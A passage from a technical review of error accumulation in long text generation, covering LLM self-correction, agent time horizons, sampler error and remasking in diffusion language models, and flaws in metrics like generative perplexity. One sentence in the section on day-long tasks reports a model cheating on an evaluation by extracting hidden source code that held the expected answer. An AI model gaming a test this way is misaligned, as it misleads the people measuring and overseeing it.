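Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, measured both. They asked models a question, then kept repeating the question with the model's latest answer attached. The two-state model of recovery applies here, with each round of checking as a step. If c is the chance that the model keeps a correct answer and r is the chance that it corrects a wrong one, accuracy approaches r/(1 − c + r). When c is 0.95 and r is 0.2, the limit is 80%. A model that starts at 60% improves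 to 65% after one round and about 69% after two. A model that starts at 90% gets worse, because it spoils more answers than it corrects.

Yang and colleagues found that the two-state formula closely matched accuracy over five rounds in tests with eight models and eight sets of questions. The models received only their latest answer, so they had no growing record of mistakes to imitate. The results may not apply to a long chain of reasoning in which every failed attempt stays in the context.

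If a reliable external test ensures that the model never replaces a correct answer, c is 1, and accuracy approaches 100% as long as the model sometimes corrects a wrong answer. Software tests can come close to ensuring this for the errors they cover. When a program fails to run, the model also gets information about what went wrong, which it wouldn't get from being asked the question again.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* calculates how accurate such checks need to be. In its procedure, a model retries each step until a result passes a check or the attempts run out. Suppose half of all results fail the check, the model has up to 12 attempts per step, and 1 in 5,000 accepted results is wrong. A 100-step task then succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that a model can make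 many mistakes in a long task and still finish it reliably.

More retries don't fix wrong results that pass the check. If later steps never repair these errors, a 100-step task reaches 95% reliability only if fewer than about 1 in 1,950 accepted results are wrong. For 1,000 steps, the limit is about 1 in 19,500. Checking can greatly reduce the reliability lost with each additional step, but an imperfect check doesn't eliminate the loss.

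METR's early observations of agents also suggest that feedback matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares failed runs and reports that a newer model was much better than an older GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. Agents still had trouble when their environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information themselves.

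### Tasks that take a person a day

Software agents have since improved enough to rule out the strongest predictions of collapse. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With a half-life of 59 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete a 12-hour task about once in 4,700 attempts. Even if the exact figures are wrong, the failure rate per hour of human work has clearly fallen substantially.

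The newest estimates are too uncertain to show which curve is right. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) then found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

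Agents can finish day-long software tasks while working from their own earlier output, so errors don't inevitably accumulate until a long run collapses. Agents can also use tools to find and repair some of their mistakes. However, a task that takes a person 12 hours may need far fewer actions from an agent, which can often write working code in one attempt. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee on work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. That result doesn't show whether accumulated mistakes caused the failures.

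Longer tasks are also riskier even if an agent never drifts. Ord gives the example of an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work. If it is just as reliable on Tuesday, its chance of completing both days' work is 25%.

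## Does denoising accumulate errors of its own?

Plain sampling from an autoregressive model reproduces exactly the distribution the model has learned. If the model gives "The cat sat" a probability of 0.0001, sampling one token at a time will produce it about once in 10,000 attempts. Any fault in the text is therefore model error, unless developers deliberately distort the probabilities with truncation. A diffusion model that fills in several tokens at once also has sampler error, so its text can be wrong even if every probability it has learned is right.

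### Filling in several words at once

Suppose two blanks must hold either "New York" or "Los Angeles", which are equally likely. A perfect model gives "New" and "Los" 50% each for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each for the second. If the sampler fills one blank and then runs the model again, the second word always matches the first. If it fills both at once, it draws the two words independently.

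| | True probability | One blank at a time | Both blanks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Los Angeles | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| New Angeles | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Los York | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Half of the pairs are now mixed. The KL divergence from the true distribution is log 2, or 0.69 nats, although the model itself has no error.

Choosing the most likely word for each blank doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true probabilities are 40% for Los Angeles, 30% for New York and 30% for New Orleans. "New" is then the most likely first word, at 60%, and "Angeles" is the most likely second word, at 40%. A sampler that fills both blanks at once will write "New Angeles" every time.

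Li and Cai (2025), in *A Convergence Theory for Diffusion Language Models*, proved a bound on this error for masked diffusion. It depends on mutual information, which is how much the rest of the text reduces the uncertainty about a token. If the sampler picks positions at random and fills at most s of them per step, then for a text of L tokens

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{2^{\lceil \log_2 s \rceil}-1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} I(x_i; x_{-i}) + ε_{\text{train}}$$

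Here $x_{-i}$ is every token except $x_i$, $I$ is the mutual information between them, and $ε_{\text{train}}$ is the model error. The factor in front is zero when the sampler fills one token per step, so the sampler error disappears. In the example with two equally likely cities, each word has mutual information of log 2 with the other, and the bound gives log 2, which is exactly right.

The table below applies the bound to a text of 1,024 tokens, with the average mutual information set at 5 nats for illustration. The last column is the expected number of pairs of neighbouring tokens that the sampler fills in the same step.

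| Tokens per step | Steps | Limit on total sampler error (nats) | Limit per token (nats) | Neighbours filled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 512 | 5 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 8 | 128 | 35 | 0.03 | 7 |
| 128 | 8 | 635 | 0.6 | 127 |

When the sampler fills two random positions per step in a long text, they are usually far apart, so they rarely depend on each other much. At 128 tokens per step, it fills about one in eight neighbouring pairs in the same step. The error is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps. Li and Cai also proved a lower bound that matches up to a constant, so no general bound can be much better.

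Sampler error of this kind is not drift. If the average mutual information doesn't change as the text gets longer, the limit on this error per token stays about the same with a fixed number of steps and falls with a fixed number of tokens per step. In block diffusion, each block adds its own sampler error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of blocks. The theorem can't rule out drift from other causes, because Li and Cai measure the model error on human text with blanks in it, not on text the model has partly written.

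Real samplers usually choose positions by confidence, not at random, and this can reduce the error further. For any set of tokens filled in one step, the sampler error is at most the sum of their entropies, leaving out the largest. This explains why DiffusionGemma accepts a token only if the entropies of the tokens ranked before it add up to no more than 0.1. If the model's probabilities are right, treating the accepted tokens as independent then adds an error of at most 0.1 per step. With two equally likely cities, each blank has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the rule accepts only one word and leaves the other for later.

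### A test with a perfect model

In a real diffusion model, sampler error and model error are hard to tell apart. In *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the model error by using a simple artificial language as the true distribution. Each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities based on how often tokens follow each other in a large collection of web pages. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. A standard algorithm can calculate the exact probabilities for every blank in this language. Tang and colleagues gave these probabilities to several published samplers, which each generated 512 texts of 1,024 tokens in 8 to 1,024 steps.

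With few steps, the samplers produced the wrong mix of neighbouring tokens even though every probability they used was exact. For all but one sampler, the error disappeared only as the number of steps approached 1,024, one per token. A sampler that has to match the learned distribution closely would therefore lose most of its speed advantage. But this language is in one respect a hard case for filling blanks in parallel, because it lacks the long-range plan or fixed phrases that would make many blanks nearly certain at once.

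The sampler from LLaDA, the masked model, was the exception. Its text did not converge to the true distribution even with 1,024 steps, and more steps made it more repetitive. Tang and colleagues suggest that the sampler relies on the confidence of a trained model, which reflects much more about language than the exact probabilities of their simple model.

The way the sampler selects tokens could produce the same bias by itself. It draws a candidate for every blank, keeps the candidates with the highest probabilities and redraws the rest later. Suppose each of two unrelated blanks should hold a common word 90% of the time and a rare word 10% of the time. If the sampler draws both, keeps the more probable candidate and redraws the other, only 5.5% of the words it writes are rare. When it draws a rare word, the other candidate is usually common, so it discards the rare word and has only a 10%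 chance of drawing a rare word again for that blank. More steps mean more rounds of selection, so the text gets less varied even when the sampler commits one token at a time.

Developers may accept this bias, as they accept the loss of diversity from truncation, but it makes common measures of quality unreliable. When Tang and colleagues sharpened the probabilities of an ordinary one-token-at-a-time generator for the same language, as a low temperature does, its generative perplexity fell from 688.4 to 1.27, apparently a huge improvement, while the variety of its phrases collapsed. MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human text, detected the same kind of collapse in a similar test on a diffusion sampler, but its score hardly differed between samplers with quite different errors in their neighbouring tokens.

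### How a wrong word takes hold

Both parallel filling and model error can put a wrong word into a text. Standard masked samplers never change a word once they have filled it in, so an error like "New Angeles" would stay in the context for every later step. Contexts with such errors never occur in training, so masked models have exposure bias too. Drift can therefore arise from one denoising step to the next, as well as along the length of the text.

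Another mismatch is that training hides words at random, whereas generation usually reveals the most confident ones first. *MDPO* (He, Renz and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this mismatch in LLaDA, which produces a complete draft at every step before blanking out the uncertain parts again. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 18.2% of final answers were right. For another 9.8% of the problems, at least one earlier draft had the right answer, but the model then replaced it with a wrong one, which the paper calls over-denoising. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the figures were 38.7% and 6.2%.

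That count is probably too high, because with 256 drafts per problem a model may reach the right answer by luck. It also leaves out answers that went from wrong to right. Every answer started as blanks, so each correct final answer became right at some point during denoising. The result shows that later steps can spoil a correct draft, but it doesn't show that they do more harm than good.

A model that reads in both directions might also become more confident in a mistake over time. In *Revise, Don't Freeze*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an autoregressive model never recalculates the probability of a word it has written. A diffusion model can recalculate it at every step using the words on both sides, but it may have chosen those words to fit the mistake, which could make the mistake seem more probable.

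For example, suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney", but based on the rest of that sentence alone it would give "Sydney" a 10% chance and "Canberra" 90%. It then adds a sentence about the harbour that is ten times as likely in a text about Sydney as in one about Canberra. This raises the probability of "Sydney" to about 53%, and a second such sentence raises it to about 92%. Even a perfect model would now keep the mistake, because the surrounding text supports it.

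Yu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not track the confidence of wrong words over time. They measured a related tendency, which they call preservation bias. They had an 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model fill in blanks, selected places where its most confident choice differed from the original text, and let it predict those words again. It repeated its own choice 70.1% of the time and recovered the original word 9.2% of the time. Some of the repeated words may have been acceptable alternatives, so 70.1% probably overstates how often the model preserves mistakes. Still, LLaDA's training does not require it to copy visible words, since its loss covers only the blanks. Yu and colleagues attribute the bias to the absence of the model's own errors from the context it was trained on.

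Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DSL-LLaDA*, tested how well models repair wrong words that they did not write. They replaced 10% of the words in human texts with random ones. LLaDA predicted the original word for only 13.1% of these, and more training of the usual kind raised the figure to only 17.2%. Training on random replacements raised it to 70.8%, but the model also changed 18% of the correct words. Adding varying amounts of continuous noise to the words during training worked better, because that model repaired 64.3% of the random words and changed only 1% of the correct ones.

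However, the model trained on continuous noise tended to keep wrong words that were plausible in meaning. The earlier "Sydney" calculation predicted the same weakness in models trained on random words.

### Ways to take a word back

Developers have tried several ways to let diffusion models change words they have already filled in. Remasking turns a filled-in word back into a blank, whereas editing replaces it directly. Some methods randomly select the words to revise, and others select them using the model's confidence.

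In its simplest form, the ReMDM sampler gives every filled-in word a small chance of becoming blank again at each step, which removes correct words at the same rate as mistakes. LLaDA2.1, a later version of LLaDA, instead replaces a word when the model's top choice for that position is a different word with a probability above a threshold.

In *Remask, Don't Replace*, Yao (2026) found two ways this editing rule can miss a mistake. In one example, the text says to "eat" medicine. The model gives "eat" a probability of 41% and "take" only 25%, so "eat" stays because it is still the most probable word. In another, the text contains "gasoline" where "water" is more probable, by 27% to 16%, but "water" falls short of the 50% threshold for a replacement. In both cases, the existing word's probability is low enough to cast doubt on it, but no alternative is probable enough to replace it.

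Yao's alternative, targeted remasking, blanks out any word whose own probability falls below 70%, without requiring a replacement. It can blank out each position at most three times, to prevent endless changes. The table shows how these methods performed on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, when Yao ran them on the same 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1 model. An autoregressive model would need one run per token.

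| Method | When a filled-in word changes | Accuracy | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Never | 86.58% | 0.28 |
| Light random remasking | 2% chance per step | 87.11% | 0.43 |
| Heavy random remasking | 10% chance per step, up to eight times | 91.28% | 2.88 |
| Editing | Another word has a probability above 50% | 89.54% | 0.26 |
| Remasking on the editing rule | Another word has a probability above 50% | 89.76% | 0.27 |
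| Targeted remasking | Its own probability is below 70% | 91.13% | 0.58 |

Yao argues that remasking is better than replacement because a wrong replacement, unlike a blank, misleads the model about the surrounding words. The size of the advantage depended on how the method picked out suspicious words. Under the editing rule, remasking solved only three more of the 1,319 problems than replacement. When the method picked out words with low probability instead, remasking solved 23 more. Leaving a blank seems to help most when the model has no good replacement yet.

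Heavy random remasking was as accurate as targeted remasking but needed about five times as many model runs, so targeting mainly saves computation here. Some of the gain from any of these methods may come from extra computation, although Yao could not match targeted remasking by giving the editing method more steps.

GSM8K is also the test on which Yao chose the settings. The same settings beat editing on 14 of 16 other question sets, with an average gain of about 0.8 percentage points across all 16, but needed at least twice as many model runs. The size of the gain can depend heavily on the setup. On CMATH, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, the gain was only 0.09 points in this comparison but 5.92 in *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026). Dream and an early LLaDA, which were never trained in correction, gained essentially nothing on GSM8K.

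#### Going back to earlier blocks

These methods revise words only within the current block, so they can't correct a mistake in a finished block. *Reversible Diffusion Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the sampler return to the previous block when blanks remain in the current one and the model isn't confident enough to fill any of them. The sampler then blanks out some of the previous block's words, with less certain words more likely to be chosen, and works on both blocks together.

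| GSM8K | Slow standard decoding | Fast block decoding | Fast decoding with backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 75.28% | 74.07% | 76.88% |
| LLaDA | 79.23% | 75.82% | 78.70% |

Backtracking recovered most or all of the accuracy that fast decoding had lost, and remained five to eight times as fast as standard decoding. It therefore looks more like a way to make fast decoding accurate than a way to improve on careful sampling. Wang and colleagues designed it to detect hesitation, so it will never revisit a mistake such as "Sydney" if the model wrote the word confidently and then continued fluently about Sydney.

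#### Training on the sampler's mistakes

In *Revise, Don't Freeze*, Yu and colleagues changed both the sampler and the training. Their sampler, D3IM, predicts every word again at each step and keeps only the most confident predictions, whether or not a position already held a word. When they used it with the unmodified LLaDA model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.3% to 48.0%. On one problem, the model kept switching the same positions between words and line breaks. Letting the model revise made the text worse because its confidence was a poor guide to which words needed revising.

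They then gave the model a short course of training on its own mistakes, which works as follows:

1. A program blanks out part of a human text, and the model fills in the blanks.
2. The program keeps the most confident 30% of those words, including any mistakes, and blanks out the rest.
3. The model learns to predict the original word at every position where it had filled in a blank, including those where its own word is still visible.

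This took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The model now repeated its own wrong choice 17.0% of the time instead of 70.1%, and recovered the original word 50.2% of the time. With the new sampler and 64 steps, its accuracy on GSM8K rose to 68.3%.

Two comparisons suggest that the match between training and sampling was responsible. The retrained model scored only 52.8% with the standard sampler, and a model given the same amount of ordinary training scored 46.2% with the new sampler. These results are some of the best evidence that exposure bias harms masked diffusion models, because the training specifically targeted the models' own errors.

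The improvement is less impressive when compared with other results. An existing correction method that needs no training reached 65.4%. The baseline was also weak because it generated 256 tokens in 64 steps, and committing four tokens at a time adds sampler error. Wang and colleagues got 79.23% from an unmodified LLaDA model of the same kind, using standard decoding under different settings. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the new method beat the original model by 30.8% to 20.4% at 64 steps, but at 256 steps the original model led by 39.2% to 36.6%. The method may therefore be correcting some errors that a sampler using more steps would not have made.

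As in scheduled sampling, the training target is always the original text, even if the model has begun a different but good sentence. *MDPO* avoids a fixed target by using reinforcement learning. It has the model denoise as it would during generation, scores the draft at every step, and rewards steps that improve the answer or lead to good later drafts. With the same number of training updates, its average scores were 9.6% higher than the previous best method's on MATH-500 and 54.2% higher on Countdown.

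#### Waiting until the last step

A sampler can also avoid committing to bad words early by waiting until the last step to choose any words. Until then, the model in *DSL-LLaDA* represents each position as a noisy mixture of possible words and refines all the positions together. This addresses sampler error directly, because the model can adjust neighbouring positions to each other before fixing the word at either one.

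The difference was large when the samplers ran the model only a few times. With 16 or fewer runs for 256 tokens, masked samplers that the researchers prevented from stopping early repeated the previous word more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the continuous sampler. Parallel filling would produce this repetition if neighbouring blanks had the same likely word. With 128 runs, the best masked sampler repeated itself slightly less than the continuous one, so delaying commitment is mainly useful for generating text very quickly.

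### Masked and uniform diffusion

Uniform-state diffusion, which corrupts text with random words instead of blanks, lets the model revise every position from the start. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic DLM+*, analysed what it costs to gain this ability. Let $B_k$ be the divergence between the model's partly denoised text and correctly corrupted human text after k steps. They prove that, under certain conditions,

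$$B_{k+1} \le η\,B_k + ρ$$

where ρ is the most error that a single step can add, and η is the share of the existing error that survives the step. In masked diffusion η is about 1, because the sampler leaves filled-in words alone. In uniform diffusion η is below 1, because each step can repair some earlier errors.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate quadratically with the number of steps in masked diffusion and linearly in uniform diffusion. These rates apply to the error summed over every intermediate stage. The same inequality gives slower growth for the error in the final text, which is all a reader sees. The table uses a ρ of 0.01 nats, and an η of 0.9 for uniform diffusion.

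| Steps | Masked, final text | Uniform, final text | Masked, sum over all stages | Uniform, sum over all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 50.5 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.10 | 5,005 | 99 |

The limit for the final masked text grows linearly, like the total divergence of an autoregressive model with constant error per token, so the result doesn't show that masked diffusion drifts in the strict sense. Taking more steps also tends to reduce the error per step, because the sampler fills in fewer tokens at a time. The table doesn't account for this because it keeps ρ fixed.

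The advantage of uniform diffusion in this analysis depends on η staying well below 1, which may not hold for plausible mistakes such as "Sydney".

A uniform model can repair errors, but it is harder to train because nearly every position has many possible originals. In published results compiled by Jiang and colleagues for small models trained on news text, one method had a test perplexity of 32.68 with masking and 40.68 with random words. Other studies have found that uniform diffusion improves faster with more data and computing power, so the difference may shrink in larger models.

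If repair mattered a great deal, extra steps should help uniform models more than masked ones, but the measurements are mixed. On the news text, increasing the number of steps from 128 to 512 lowered generative perplexity from 117 to 106 for a uniform model and from 94 to 78 for a masked one. On web pages, increasing it from 128 to 1,024 lowered perplexity from 153 to 52 for a uniform model and from 81 to 47 for a masked version of the same method. The uniform model gained more there, but it started much worse and was still behind at the end.

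Jiang and colleagues also tried a compromise, replacing words with others of similar meaning. This makes the task easier than uniform diffusion and trains the model on more plausible errors. But once a few related words had appeared, the model became more likely to choose others from the same group, and one passage turned into "bone bone bone completely destroyed". The denoising model was reinforcing its own output, much as an autoregressive model does when it repeats phrases. Adding some random words during training and penalising overused groups of words during generation largely prevented this feedback loop.

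### Sampling drift in continuous diffusion

Researchers described drift in diffusion models before these debates about text. *Consistent Diffusion Models* (Daras, Dimakis and colleagues, 2023) used the term "sampling drift" for image generators that turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. Each step uses a learned function called the score to estimate how to make a noisy image more probable. A slightly wrong score produces an image slightly unlike the noisy images from training. The model tends to be less accurate on such images, so its next error is larger. Critics of autoregressive models describe the same feedback, with tokens in place of denoising steps.

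Daras and colleagues could not simply train the model on its own drifting images, because nobody knows the correct score for them. They used a condition that every correct model must satisfy. Let $h(x,t)$ be the model's estimate of the average clean image behind a noisy image x at noise level t. If the model starts from x and completes the denoising many times, the results should average out to that estimate:

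$$h(x,t) = \mathbb{E}_h[x_0 \mid x_t = x]$$

where $x_0$ is the finished image. If the model predicts an average brightness of 0.6 for some pixel, for instance, but its finished images average 0.7 there, its predictions at different noise levels contradict each other.

Daras and colleagues proved that a model is correct everywhere if three things are true: it meets this condition everywhere, its score is a valid score for some distribution, and it is exactly right on even a small region of images at one noise level. Adding the condition to training produced the best results at the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and improved on their baseline for two collections of faces. Better images are only indirect evidence of less drift, since extra training constraints can improve images in other ways.

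A similar condition for text would miss some errors, because it checks averages for individual words and not whether the words fit together. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, and a sampler fills in both words at once, choosing each independently. Every word then appears as often as the model predicted, but half of the pairs are mixed, such as "New Angeles".

Small errors in the score need not build up, however. Standard theory bounds the difference between real and generated images by a sum of several terms, one of which is $ε\sqrt{T}$. Here ε is the error in the score and T is the diffusion time, which measures how much noise the model has to remove. Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026), in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, show that this growth with T can come from the method of proof. The standard argument compares the whole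 path from noise to image, so it counts an early error even if later steps erase it. They compared only the finished images and replaced that term with

$$ε\sqrt{1+\log(1+C)} + ε^2T$$

up to constant factors. C is the Poincaré constant of the real distribution, which is small if the distribution forms one well-connected region and large if it has separate clusters. With an ε of 0.01, a T of 20 and a C of 1, the old term is about 0.045 and the new ones add up to 0.015. The main term no longer grows with T, although the smaller one does. The reason is that errors made while the image is still mostly noise have little effect on a well-connected distribution, because later steps wash them out.

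When the data form separate clusters, whether errors build up depends on what you measure. A model that generates pictures of cats and dogs may correctly reproduce any property that is equally common in both, while errors build up in the proportion of cats. Giapitzakis and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why image generators make convincing pictures but produce some categories too often.

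None of this carries over directly to language. The theorem covers continuous noise, while most large text diffusion models use blanks or random words. T is also the amount of noise, not the length of the text, so an error that doesn't grow with T could still grow with the length of the document. And text probably looks more like many separate clusters than one connected region, because changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" may require changing several other words too, and the sentences in between would be inconsistent. Giapitzakis and colleagues believe a similar result exists for random step-by-step processes in general, which would include discrete text diffusion, but they leave it as an open problem.

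## Which approach writes better long text?

In a September 2026 test, human raters favoured autoregressive models by a wide margin, but the passages were too short to show drift. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) paired 60 machine-written passages with human ones of similar length, between 120 and 190 tokens. Two sizes of GPT-2 and four diffusion or flow models (flow models are closely related to diffusion models) generated the machine passages without a prompt. Two people read each pair without knowing which text was human, then chose the better and more coherent one or called it a tie.

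| Model | Parameters | Raters preferred the human text | Tie | Raters preferred the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 774 million | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| GPT-2-medium | 355 million | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| ELF-L | 652 million | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| SEDD | 170 million | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| LangFlow | 171 million | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| MDLM | 170 million | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, human text won 47.5% of judgments against GPT-2 and 88.8% against the diffusion and flow models. Its lead over GPT-2 was 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −20 to 47.5), so the 20 GPT-2 passages are too few to establish that raters preferred human writing. Its lead over the other four models was 80 points (64 to 94), so the difference between GPT-2 and those models is unlikely to be due to chance.

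The test closely matched only the length of the text. Three of the four diffusion and flow models had less than half as many parameters as the smaller GPT-2. Size can't fully explain the results, because ELF-L is nearly twice as large as GPT-2-medium and still did much worse, although each model contributed only ten passages. The models also differed in training data and computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on its own collection of web pages, while MDLM's developers used OpenWebText, a public imitation of that collection.

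GPT-2 also benefited from top-p sampling, and another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much this could matter. They gave models 128 tokens of human text to continue and measured how far the continuations were from human ones, using a score called CHORD. They calculate it by feeding each text to a large language model with a prompt about coherence, then comparing the model's internal representations of machine and human texts. GPT-2-medium was 58 units from human text with top-p sampling, 145 at a high temperature and 217 with greedy decoding. SEDD was at 244 and MDLM at 291. Changing only the sampling method therefore moved GPT-2 most of the way from its best score to SEDD's.

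A second human study gave a more mixed result. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, asked nine people to compare 35-word openings from twelve models and from real web pages. They turned 300 of these comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Source | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| ELF-M | 1,628 |
| Plaid | 1,594 |
| Human text | 1,555 |
| LangFlow | 1,552 |
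| Autoregressive model | 1,511 |
| MDLM | 1,406 |
| SEDD | 1,349 |

Under the usual Elo formula, raters would prefer Plaid to the autoregressive model about 62% of the time, and the autoregressive model to MDLM about 65% of the time. But human text ranked only third, which suggests that 35 words are too few to judge by, or that a few dozen comparisons per source are too few. The models were again not matched for size, since Plaid has 1.3 billion parameters.

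Both studies tested LangFlow. Raters put its text level with human text after 35 words, but it won none of its comparisons at 120 to 190 tokens. The studies used different raters and passages, so this isn't a controlled test of length. Still, the same pattern would appear if the model wrote plausible phrases that didn't add up to a coherent passage. The text wouldn't have to get worse as it went on, because a longer passage gives readers more chance to notice the problem.

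### How repetitive text gets a good score

Human ratings are expensive, so most comparisons use generative perplexity, usually with GPT-2-large as the scorer. It looks like ordinary perplexity but behaves differently. Write q for the model under test, r for the scorer and T for the length of the text. Then, as Franca and Tong show,

$$\log(\text{generative perplexity}) = \frac{1}{T}\Big[H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r)\Big]$$

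Here H(q) is the entropy of the model's whole texts, which measures how varied they are. Generative perplexity depends on this term, so a model can improve its score by writing less varied text. Ordinary log loss has a similar formula, but its entropy term is the entropy of human text, which is the same for every model.

A model gets the lowest (best) generative perplexity by always writing the one passage that is most predictable to the scorer. If the scorer's own texts average 3 nats per token, a perfect copy of the scorer gets about 20. A model that always writes the same passage, at 1 nat per token, gets about 2.7.

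Researchers therefore often report unigram entropy as well. This measures the variety of tokens within a single text, whereas entropy per step measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A text made up of two tokens used equally often has a unigram entropy of 0.69 nats, and a text of 1,024 tokens, all different, has 6.93 nats. Researchers can detect most repetitive text by its low unigram entropy.

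Franca and Tong showed that nonsense can score well on both numbers at once. They wrote simple programs that produce text without a language model, and scored them alongside real models on 1,024-token texts. The last column is MAUVE, which measures how closely text statistically resembles human text, where 1 is best.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
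| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Autoregressive model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| The 400 most common tokens, in the same order every time | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Random draws from the 64 most common tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

The list of 400 tokens begins with punctuation and words like "the", "to" and "of". It has a lower perplexity than any model in the table and a higher unigram entropy than human text. Its perplexity is probably low because the list repeats after 400 tokens, so the scorer can predict most of the remaining 624 from the first pass. Random common words also have a lower perplexity than MDLM, but their entropy is low enough to identify them.

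Measuring entropy at each position across texts would detect the fixed list, because a model that writes the same passage every time has zero entropy at every position. MAUVE detects both programs, but Liu and colleagues found that it scored SEDD and MDLM as closer to human text than either GPT-2 model, the opposite of what their raters thought.

Franca and Tong recommend reporting several measures that would fail in different ways. On six measures of similarity to human text, their autoregressive model had the best average rank, but no model was best on all six. Plaid was closest to human text on two. One of these is based on how well a compression program tuned to one set of texts can compress the other set.

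### A rounding problem that flattered diffusion

Generative perplexity also hid a fault in the code researchers used to sample from masked diffusion models. Early results suggested that these models outperformed autoregressive ones with enough denoising steps. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, traced this apparent advantage to rounding.

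To choose a word at random, the program adds a random number to the logarithm of each candidate's probability, then picks the candidate with the highest total. An unlikely word needs a very large random number to be picked. The random number can reach 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic but only about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, so 32-bit programs pick unlikely words less often than they should.

Zheng and colleagues found no notable effect from 32-bit rounding when a model fills in one token at a time, as autoregressive models do. But a masked diffusion sampler that takes many small steps usually leaves a given blank unfilled at each step, so every word has only a tiny chance of being chosen. With 50,000 steps, the sampler should fill a given blank at the first step about once in 50,000 attempts, and a word with a probability of 0.1% should appear there once in 50 million attempts. The rounding cuts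 this to about once in a billion, while a word with a probability of 10% keeps about 97% of its proper chance. The rounding therefore acts like truncation, and its effect increases with the number of steps.

When Zheng and colleagues generated text in 2,048 steps, 32-bit sampling gave a generative perplexity of 31 and a unigram entropy of 5.17. Switching to 64-bit sampling raised them to 126 and 5.66. Capping the 64-bit numbers at the lower 32-bit ceiling brought perplexity and entropy back down to 29 and 5.12, which confirmed that the ceiling was the cause. Near 50,000 steps, perplexity fell below 15, and one passage consisted largely of the word "lane".

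After correcting the fault, Zheng and colleagues compared an autoregressive model with two masked diffusion models. All three had the same architecture, training data and training settings, and each generated 1,024 tokens. The diffusion models had a perplexity of about 100 and the autoregressive model below 40, at similar levels of unigram entropy. Lowering the temperature reduced the diffusion models' perplexity but also their entropy, and at any given entropy their perplexity was still much higher than the autoregressive model's. This is one of the best-matched comparisons of generated text, although the models are small and were tested at only one length.

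Many researchers now sample in 64-bit arithmetic, as in *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) and *Beyond Masks* (2026). *Beyond Masks* also reports unigram entropy. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) gives 32-bit and 64-bit scores side by side. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the new model's temperature until its entropy is comparable to that of competing masked diffusion models. This makes the perplexities easier to compare, because no model can get a better score simply by using fewer different words.

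Like rounding, removing words below a cutoff probability can make the score misleading. In *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025), generative perplexity fell to suspiciously low values as the cutoff rose, but the text became repetitive.

### What happens at greater lengths

Few studies test both autoregressive and diffusion models at more than one text length. Liu and colleagues shortened the same texts to different lengths and measured CHORD at each.

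| Distance from human text | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 384 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 219 | 361 | 439 | 365 |
| GPT-2-medium | 331 | 507 | 611 | 522 |
| ELF-L | 726 | 962 | 1,082 | 1,059 |
| LangFlow | 906 | 973 | 1,061 | 956 |
| SEDD | 962 | 1,108 | 1,208 | 1,046 |
| MDLM | 954 | 1,117 | 1,209 | 1,060 |

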